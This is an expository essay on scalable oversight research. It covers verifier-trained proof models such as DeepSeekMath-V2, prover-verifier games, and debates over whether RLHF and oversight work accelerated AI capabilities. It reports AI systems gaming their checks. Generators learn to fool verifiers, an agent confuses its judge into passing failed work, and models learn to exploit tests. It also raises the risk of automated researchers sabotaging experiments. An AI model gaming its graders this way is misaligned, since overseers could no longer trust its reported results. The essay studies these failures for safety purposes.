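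An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues described the tax for process supervision as negative, and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt the method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, also from 2023, lists the same result among methods for getting more out of an existing model, and puts process supervision's advantage over outcome supervision at about 8%.

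The experiment is only partial evidence for a "negative alignment tax." Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward model and deliberately left the generator unchanged, so the gain came from better selection of answers at run time. They also measured only accuracy. They argued, but did not test, that rewarding steps people endorse is safer because it gives a model less reason to exploit flaws in how its final answers are scored.

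### A verifier trained to find real faults

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a generator on a critic's scores, a step OpenAI had left out. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. They had found that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

They began with the verifier. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and predicted the grade s. Its reward for a predicted grade s′ was

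1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it kept to the required format.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier gets full marks for predicting 0, even if it invents all the faults it lists. Similarly, a critic of the manager's contract answer could be right that leaving is not free but cite a clause that has nothing to do with fees.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured that quality. Since training had rewarded the verifier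 for high meta-verifier scores, some of the rise could come from reports that score higher without being better.

The generator came next. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded it for both parts:

R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

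The second term multiplies two scores. One measures how close the generator's grade for its own work is to the verifier's grade, and the other, from the meta-verifier, measures whether the faults the generator reports in that work are real. The table gives the highest possible reward in five cases.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
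| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator always receives more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but it receives much more for a good proof than for an honest account of a bad one. Its best strategy is to find faults and fix them before submitting. Honesty is judged by the verifier, though, so if both models miss a flaw, the generator receives full reward for calling the proof correct.

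As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Earlier work on models that learn from their own filtered answers found that the generation–verification gap shrank to zero within a few rounds. Shao and colleagues tried to keep it open by spending more computation on checking. Their procedure for labelling a new proof is:

1. The verifier examines the proof many times, independently.
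2. Each time it reports a fault, several meta-verifications check the report, and a majority must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest grade that any report gave, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1.
5. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human grading. Spot checks showed its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Each round trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights, so the final model had learned both to verify and to generate.

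For the hardest problems, the system added a large search. It wrote 64 proofs and checked each 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the reports from its checks, and wrote a revision for every pair. It repeated this process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check independently had a 90% chance of missing a certain flaw, the flawed proof would pass all 64 only about once in 850 tries, but checks by a single model are unlikely to be independent.

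The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs and found that when the system failed to solve a problem, it had usually identified real faults in its own attempt.

These scores combine a training gain with a very large run-time gain, which can be separated by looking at single attempts. On 91 contest problems of more moderate difficulty, the model's single attempts scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded them, and training had rewarded the model for high scores from that verifier. Shao and colleagues did not test the same base model trained without a critic, so the size of the training gain remains unknown.

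The reward term for honest self-assessment may not be necessary for strong results. Moshkov and colleagues trained one model in NVIDIA's gold-medal system from 2026 by reinforcement learning with nearly the same reward, but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. They did not test what the term would have added. Checking was still a large part of training for the system's other specialist model, as about 70% of its 415,000 examples were judgements of proofs or of other judgements. That model also wrote proofs in the contest.

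### Criticism of criticism

Oversight researchers had proposed much the same idea as meta-verification for a different purpose. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) addresses cases where a person may be unable to judge an answer, or even a critique of it, but might still be able to judge a critique of the critique. Each level narrows the question and turns an absolute judgement ("Is this right?") into a comparison, which people tend to find easier. The method helped in experiments with human judges. Models working alone seem to need more training for it, since they tended to add up the earlier judgements instead of looking for the decisive error.

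DeepSeek relied on the same assumption, that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the oversight proposal, a person uses the chain to reach a better final verdict. In DeepSeek's final rounds, the chain produced training data, and the only human review was the experts' spot checks. A technique that lets a person oversee a stronger model can therefore also let a developer train a stronger model with less human help.

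Meta-verification can reject a critic's false alarms, much as contractors deleted CriticGPT's mistaken comments, but it can't catch a fault the critic misses, because there is no report to review. This limitation matters for both uses. DeepSeek relied on repeated checks to reduce such misses.

### Does learning to check teach a model to solve?

DeepSeek's results leave open whether learning to check answers helps a model solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in isolation by training small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in two ways. Ordinary training rewarded the model for right answers. In the other method, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, a program marked them against the known answer, and the researchers picked equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The model was then rewarded only for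 correctly judging whether each of these answers was right.

They gave both versions 1,000 training steps and tested them on solving problems from six benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
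| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check were about as accurate as models trained to solve, and their answers were shorter. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which were higher than with either kind alone for the smallest and largest models but not for the middle one. Chen and colleagues think the models had learned to notice their own mistakes midway through a solution. When the researchers planted errors in partial solutions, the model trained to check recovered more often than the others.

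Matching ordinary training may be a low bar here. On 500 competition problems, a majority vote by the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 52.2% of the time. Ordinary training raised this to only 54.2%, and training to check raised it to only 55.2%. On AIME 2025, one of the hardest tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 11.7% after learning to check, compared with 18.1% after ordinary training.

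Chen and colleagues report that skill does not transfer in the other direction, from solving to checking, but this was true only of the two smaller models. When the smallest model judged another model's solutions, learning to solve changed its accuracy from 45.6% to 46.0%, while learning to check raised it to 62.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, learning to solve raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as learning to check, which raised it to 69.5%. The asymmetry may disappear in larger models.

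Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, began with a stronger model, a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary training. They first trained a verifier without human feedback. A model that cannot find the flaw in a solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. So they had the model write criticism while seeing the correct solution, and trained a copy to write the same criticism without seeing it.

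They then trained the generator in a loop with this verifier, whose weights stayed fixed. The generator attempted a problem, read the criticism and revised its answer, possibly several times. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so it could have relied on the verifier to correct a poor first attempt. Yet first attempts made without the verifier improved from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems, and from 36.7% to 47.7% on a slightly easier set. Extending the ordinary training by the same amount produced no improvement.

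This is some of the best evidence that training with a critique protocol can improve a model even when it works alone, because the model was tested alone before and after training, with a control for further training. The evidence covers only mathematics and one fairly small model, with about 150 test problems at each level of difficulty.

A good critic mattered less for that gain than practice in revising. In another version of the experiment, the generator criticised its own work and no model saw a correct solution. Over both sets of problems, the score for first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. The verifier's quality made more difference after 20 rounds of checking and revision at run time, when the generator scored 39.4% with self-criticism and 43.3% with the trained verifier.

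Wu and Raghunathan also tried to improve their verifier with a meta-verifier and saw little effect. They did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so their result is weak evidence about how well DeepSeek's worked.

Both studies based the reward on known answers, so a critic that misjudged an answer could waste the generator's time but could not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. Oversight research is mostly about questions whose answers nobody knows. For those questions, the critic's verdict has to be the reward, as it was at DeepSeek.

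### Accuracy lost to make answers checkable

Training a model for accuracy alone can make it harder to oversee. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Accuracy rose, but the written solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

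The researchers then tried a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much computation. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover is then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with right solutions when it plays the helpful role and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions become training material for the next verifier.

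Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could before training. But it never became as accurate as the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

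After training with the game, the prover therefore solved more problems than before, but fewer than it would have solved if the developer had ignored legibility. A developer choosing between the two methods would care about this shortfall, which is the tax.

The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. If so, using the same model as generator and verifier, as DeepSeek did, carries some risk.

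They also suggested how to avoid the tax. One model would reason freely, and a second would turn the result into a solution that people could check. Kim and Lee built this with small models. Their solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover trained in a game like the original reached only 22.3%, though they note that it had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the difference. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translation is also written after the solver has finished, so it need not resemble the reasoning that produced the answer.

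### Generators that learn to fool the verifier

The sneaky prover is meant to produce convincing mistakes, but ordinary training can also produce them by accident. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the misleading solutions generally made it take longer to fool.

A critic that works well as a filter can still fail as a training reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to contract questions are correct, 78% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but cite a clause that looks relevant. The critic accepts 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the wrong ones with a misleading citation. In each round, the developer trains the model to reproduce the accepted answers, so the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the critic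 accepts it.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 85% | 82% |
| 14 | 47% | 88% |
| 20 | 24% | 91% |

The model improves quickly at first because nearly all its errors are the kind the critic catches. Later, misleading citations become dominant because the critic accepts them slightly more often than right answers. The developer sees only the last column, where the values keep rising.

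*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Researchers trained models on medical questions with two different verifiers. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time, and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker verifier, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although the verifier's own scores had risen sharply. With the stronger verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended.

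The most important factor is whether the verifier scores some wrong answers above right ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes experiments in which a flawed verifier supplied the reward while an exact program recorded whether each answer was correct. Errors did no harm if they left right answers ranked above wrong ones, as the errors of a language model judge did. Verifiers that were too lenient in particular ways reduced the model's real accuracy. In the contract example, a critic that accepted only 70% of the misleading citations would make many mistakes, but training would still favor right answers in the end.

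Models can also learn to exploit the flaws of a language model judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment in which a generator was rewarded for an empty opening phrase. Eventually 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to confuse its judge into passing failed work until the researchers added another check. The problem was milder in Constitutional AI, where models trained for too long began to reassure users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts.

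Models can also learn to cheat from training examples. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to exploit their tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that had not seen those examples, two learned to cheat, and their performance stopped improving rather than collapsing.

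One remedy is to audit some of the answers the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses when training raises the verifier's reward but makes answers less correct, and proposes a correction based on audits. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell during training without the correction and rose with it. Audits can work early, while misleading answers are still uncommon. At the start of the contract example, about 7% of accepted answers are misleading, so a lawyer who read 30 accepted answers would have roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one misleading answer.

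## Has oversight research brought capability gains forward?

An oversight method can raise capability even if oversight research didn't make the gain arrive sooner. Suppose safety researchers publish a method in 2018 that companies would have discovered anyway in 2020. If companies can use it at once, the researchers have brought the gain forward by two years. If no company has a use for it until 2022, they have brought nothing forward, however valuable the method is.

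Any estimate of how much oversight research brought capability gains forward depends on guessing what other people would have done without it. Researchers have argued about this in the most detail in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

### The defence of human feedback

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as groundwork for amplification and debate, which also learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought such judgements cost too much to be a practical way to train AI. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 planning to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with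 debate.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, responds to the charge that this work sped up dangerous AI. He makes four main arguments:

- RLHF was not yet important to companies' income, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.
- As RLHF became more valuable, other people would have developed it anyway.
- Safety researchers are a small part of the field and don't aim for speed, so their accidental contribution to capability should be a small part of total progress.
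- If researchers hold back useful methods, people underestimate AI for longer, and progress is faster and more abrupt once they notice.

He guesses that he was among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, though not among the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. A 0.3% speedup over four years is about four days, which fits his guess that powerful AI will arrive a few days earlier because of him.

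### Did ChatGPT need it?

Christiano's post appeared in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. One commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Soon afterwards, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users faster than any consumer application before it.

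Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people would have noticed the improvement by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 at the latest. On this view, ChatGPT brought the public's attention forward by at most about four months.

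The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that people had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered text-davinci-003 only modestly better, but the two may have had different training data. Because both learned from human ratings, the comparison mostly shows what reinforcement learning added, and gives little evidence about how a model without any human feedback would have done.

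Average quality may also be the wrong comparison, since a company can't easily sell a chatbot that threatens its customers, however good its usual answers are. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, became hostile to some users. The commenter believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and took its hostility as evidence that chatbots needed RLHF to be commercially viable. Another participant replied that Sydney also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggested that it was poorly trained in general. Sydney is weak evidence because the commenter was guessing about how Microsoft trained it. Still, RLHF plausibly did more to make chatbots safe to release than to make them more accurate.

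The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The commenter estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, human-level AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected more of the new money to go directly into building such systems.

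These estimates are about a product, and the contribution of safety research is only part of that:

time gained through the research = time gained through ChatGPT × share due to RLHF × share of RLHF's effect due to safety researchers.

The commenter attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. If half of that depended on safety researchers, 8 to 16 weeks becomes two to four weeks. If RLHF accounted for only a fifth of ChatGPT's impact, and half of that again depended on safety researchers, Christiano's one to four weeks becomes one to three days. Only the commenter's half for RLHF is an estimate, and the other shares are illustrative. Even the higher result is less than a month, but a figure in weeks leaves out the commenter's main worry, that more companies would join the race and make AI harder to regulate.

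### Would someone else have done it?

The commenter argued that before ChatGPT, no lab had built its own RLHF system without help from OpenAI's safety researchers. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had used human feedback to train a chatbot called Sparrow, but Irving had joined DeepMind by then and was a senior author on the project. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. The commenter was unconvinced, because Schulman was also motivated by safety.

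The early users of RLHF are therefore poor evidence that others would have invented it independently. Its later spread is also poor evidence, since everyone could read the published papers. The best evidence that others would have invented it is that the basic idea was simple. Some critics deny that RLHF was progress in safety because, they argue, rewarding an AI for what people like is one of the oldest ideas in the field. If they are right, companies would probably have tried it once they had chatbots good enough to sell. Any estimate in years of how much sooner RLHF arrived would be too precise, but safety researchers clearly developed it before there was much commercial reason to.

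Another commenter argued that either others would have developed RLHF anyway, so the early work made no difference, or they wouldn't have, and the safety researchers are to blame for the capability gains. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually. This applies to harms as well as benefits, so his defence depends on the timing. RLHF had little commercial value between 2017 and 2020, while safety researchers could use those years to start on harder problems.

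He says they gained less from the head start than he had hoped. He had expected debate and task-splitting to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but his estimate was off by a factor of about 100. He regards this as the most compelling argument against the work's impact, because researchers could have waited for larger models and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. He also thinks the bigger argument that safety researchers did harm is about their role in training language models at all, rather than RLHF.

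People can easily blame safety research for capability gains it didn't cause, though. One commenter said GPT began as an alignment strategy, then withdrew the claim after checking. Google researchers working on ordinary language tasks had introduced the transformer, the network design GPT uses. Alec Radford at OpenAI then developed GPT's pretraining method for reasons unrelated to alignment.

### Where votes, debates and verifiers came from

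The case that oversight research came first is weaker for most methods that improve answers than it is for RLHF. Voting came from Google researchers who wanted more accurate reasoning, and oversight researchers adopted it later. Trained verifiers also began as a way to raise accuracy. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to score solutions to grade-school math problems, so that a system could generate many solutions and keep the best. The following year, OpenAI published its work on critics that help human reviewers.

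Multi-agent debate has a clearer link to oversight. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to make answers more accurate, and described the 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues as the most similar earlier work. But multi-agent debate usually does no better than a vote over the same number of answers, so oversight research can't have brought much capability forward this way, even if it inspired the method.

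Process supervision, which rewards each step of a solution, is harder to classify. Lightman and colleagues presented it partly as a safety method with a negative alignment tax. But in a talk hosted by OpenAI, Hunter Lightman said he worked on a team, MathGen, that was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes MathGen as instrumental in creating the company's reasoning models, the first of which, o1, came out in 2024. Process supervision could count as safety work that raised capability if research is classified by the benefits a paper lists, but it would count as capability work that also had safety benefits if research is classified by the team's goal.

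Even companies that only want better products run into the central problem of oversight. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Hsu, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, explains that earlier reasoning models did well on tasks that are easy to check. The tasks people want help with are harder to mark as right or wrong, and proofs are a step towards them. Safety researchers study oversight for much the same reason.

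### What DeepSeek's reference list can show

DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing model whose training reward came from a verifier, might look like it was invented independently of oversight research. The paper by Shao and colleagues cites 18 works, none about debate, critique or scalable oversight, and its stated aim is more capable mathematical AI.

The missing citations are weak evidence against influence, because the list also leaves out Cobbe's verifiers and Lightman's process supervision, which are obvious predecessors in mathematics. A paper that omits those could easily omit oversight research that influenced it too. Suppose the chance of such influence was 50% before seeing the list. If an influenced paper had an 80% chance of citing no oversight research, and an uninfluenced one had a 95% chance, seeing the list should lower the 50% only to 46%.

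Ideas can also arrive indirectly. Shao and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that MathGen helped to make possible. Their training algorithm is a variant of PPO, which OpenAI had used for RLHF. RLHF researchers were among the first to use PPO to train language models on learned rewards, though PPO did not come from safety research. DeepSeek's staff may also have picked up ideas from talks, blog posts or colleagues, which would not appear in a reference list.

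One detail in the paper does support independent invention. Before DeepSeek automated its labelling, it had the verifier examine each proof several times and show the possible faults to human experts, to speed up their grading. OpenAI's critics helped human reviewers in nearly the same way. The researchers describe using this oversight protocol first to save experts' time and then as a step towards needing fewer experts. A company could plausibly develop it for those reasons alone.

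### Work that companies would do anyway

If companies have their own reasons to develop oversight, safety researchers might do better to work on something else. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, by Ajeya Cotra, argued for having people help train models that already outperform them at particular tasks. It addressed the objections that this work was not very neglected, felt suspiciously similar to commercialization, and might worsen races between developers.

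The same dispute appears in the forum discussion of *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. The post argues that developers should make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge without AI help, rather than try to build systems such as an AI chief executive, whose decisions people can't evaluate. Anyone who accepts that goal will see scalable oversight mostly as capability research, since its purpose is to make the harder tasks trainable.

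One commenter in the thread argues that, as models improve, companies will have strong incentives to find training methods that work beyond human ability, and will make this a top priority once it becomes feasible. The commenter sees no reason for safety researchers to set aside other safety research to do this work for them, but makes an exception for supervision specific to human values, such as judging effects on people's wellbeing.

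If companies will do the work anyway, safety researchers who do it first cause little acceleration, but they also add little safety. The post itself advises extreme caution with the excuse that someone else will do it if we don't. A researcher's choice can affect what others consider acceptable, and there may be tipping points at which one group's restraint makes a large difference.

Another commenter replied that the danger comes mainly from building smarter models, whatever tasks people give them. If developers keep building them but can train them only on outcomes that are easy to measure, the models will become better at predicting and manipulating those measurements. On this view, a norm against larger models makes more sense than a norm against teaching existing models to do complex work.

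Some safety researchers count the capability gain as a benefit. If better oversight makes a small model as useful as a larger one would be without it, a developer can get the same work from a base model that is less likely to deceive its overseers. A developer that also applies the method to the larger model gets a more capable system but loses this advantage.

In another version of the safety case, oversight adds hardly any capability. Suppose a developer could train a model on unreliable labels for hard tasks and still get most of the ability that reliable labels would give. The model would become capable either way, but with unreliable labels it might learn to please the labeller. Methods such as internal coherence maximization, which looks for labels that fit together, could then change what the model learns to aim at without making it much more capable. The argument relies on the unproven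 assumption that the labels found this way are the ones an honest model would give.

### Who checks the assistant?

The strongest reason to work on oversight despite its capability gains is that developers may need it before they can rely on strong AI for anything important, including safety research. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, described a plan to use AI systems to do alignment research. Their number can grow much faster than that of human researchers because adding more of them only takes more chips. This helps only if someone can tell whether their research is any good.

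*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes supervising an agent smarter than humans and supervising AI on hard tasks as in some sense the same problem. This makes overlap with capability research hard to avoid, because a method that can tell good work from bad on a hard task can supply a reward for training on that task.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises an objection that its author considers more serious than the capability gains. If people use an AI assistant to judge a new system, their judgement is only as trustworthy as the assistant. The argument that the new system is safe then depends on the assistant being safe, which in turn depends on an earlier assistant being safe. Like a proof by induction, this argument needs a first case, but nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant.

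Even if the first generation is safe, mistakes can add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing safety on to the next, the chance that safety survives is about 86% over three generations and 60% over ten. This is one reason some researchers want oversight to target AI at or somewhat above human level, and don't expect these methods to work for arbitrarily powerful systems.

The post suggests a more cautious use that partly avoids the circularity. A developer would have people judge a system both with and without AI help, and deploy it only if both judgements were favorable. If unaided reviewers missed 20% of unsafe systems, assisted reviewers missed 10%, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 2%. If the assistant were untrustworthy and approved everything, they would miss 20%, which is no worse than having no assistant. But this works only for tasks that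 people can judge unaided, so it doesn't help with the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes starting with work that is easier to evaluate. Experiments give results that people can check, whereas the main test of conceptual research is whether people find it convincing after thinking about it. Automated researchers could first run many experiments on oversight, how training generalises and detecting deception. People could then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual work. This makes the first automated researchers' work easier to check, but someone still has to establish that they aren't sabotaging the experiments.

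### Publishing or withholding

Researchers who do this work also have to decide whether to publish it. Some people in the field think labs probably don't want to publish scalable oversight research by default, because it is so useful for capability. But if labs withhold it, other developers may train equally strong models with worse supervision. Some have suggested that a trusted intermediary could decide which details are safe to share, though they aren't sure the safety-relevant parts can be separated from the rest.

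The time gained by keeping a method secret depends on how soon someone else publishes a comparable one. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results at the mathematics olympiad without releasing their full training methods. In November, DeepSeek released a model and a description of how it trained the verifier. The accompanying paper, by Shao and colleagues, cites Google DeepMind's result as an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. Secrecy therefore delayed publication of a comparable method by at most about four months, and the announcements may have encouraged competitors to look for one.

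If a rival will publish the same method in four months, withholding it delays other developers' capability work by up to four months and keeps the method from their safety teams for the same period. The case for withholding is strongest when a method gives a large training gain and other developers would use it mainly for that. It is much weaker for findings about how oversight fails, such as how often verifiers accept wrong proofs, because other developers need those findings to judge their own systems.

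Developers also benefit when outsiders make progress. In 2025, Anthropic published a list of open problems in AI safety, including many it wanted solved but lacked the capacity to work on. Outside researchers can take up such problems more easily if they know what the labs have already tried.

Researchers may not be the best judges of whether their own work is safe to publish. They tend to be attached to it, and the people least worried about a line of research are the most likely to pursue it. A participant in Christiano's discussion with his critics made this point and concluded that outside review of such decisions would be reasonable.

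## Can progress in oversight be measured apart from capability?

Researchers deciding whether to publish a method want to know how much it helps overseers and how much it helps the model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that many safety benchmarks don't separate the two, because scores rise whenever models become more capable. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing. They want researchers to aim for differential safety progress, or technical improvements that raise a system's safety more than its other properties.

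### Benchmarks that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues tested dozens of open models. For the chat models, their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capability score.
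3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order.

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. Two of them, QuALITY and GPQA, supply questions for oversight experiments.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
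|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long stories | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

The capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks, so a typical benchmark should correlate about 84% with it (the square root of 0.708). QuALITY and GPQA therefore behave like ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues conclude that many oversight methods developed on such datasets are repackaged ways of making models more capable.

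Sometimes a different formula is enough to separate safety from capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while another, root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. (These figures compare calibration with accuracy on one exam, not with the twelve-benchmark score.) If a is the model's accuracy when it reports confidence c, then

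Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a).

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term, which is zero for both models, and a term that depends on accuracy, which accounts for the whole difference. RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone.

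### A score on the questions is not the protocol's effect

The correlations for QuALITY and GPQA are based on how well models answer the questions on their own. An oversight experiment instead tests whether the same judge does better with a protocol than without it. Khan and colleagues, for example, hid the stories from the judge and measured how much a debate helped. Pupils' marks in a mathematics exam also track their general ability, but a school can still use them to test whether a new teaching method works.

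To apply the correlation method to debate, researchers would have to measure debate's effect with many models and compare the results with the models' capability scores. Even then, a high correlation could be good news, because it would mean that debate helps judges more as models improve.

The criticism does apply to papers that report only a system's final accuracy on such questions, since a better model would also raise that accuracy. Ren and colleagues complain that "scalable oversight" increasingly means step-by-step feedback that improves mathematics. Lightman and colleagues' work on process supervision fits that description, because they argued for a safety benefit but measured only accuracy.

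Ren and colleagues address the objection that researchers can control for capability by comparing methods on a single model. They consider norms of this kind weak, because early research on robustness to corrupted images controlled for capability and later work gradually stopped doing so. This worry is reasonable for a public leaderboard but matters less for an experiment testing a protocol, where the main result is the comparison with and without the protocol.

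### Replies and later studies

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post by some of the same researchers, summarises the study. One commenter objected that the correlations reflect past models more than they reflect the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the models and benchmarks chosen, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding which safety problems will persist as models grow.

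The post advises safety researchers to leave properties that correlate highly with capability to capability researchers, since ordinary progress will improve them anyway. That advice is harder to apply to oversight, because a more capable model will answer more GPQA questions correctly, but the person checking its answers won't know any more chemistry than before.

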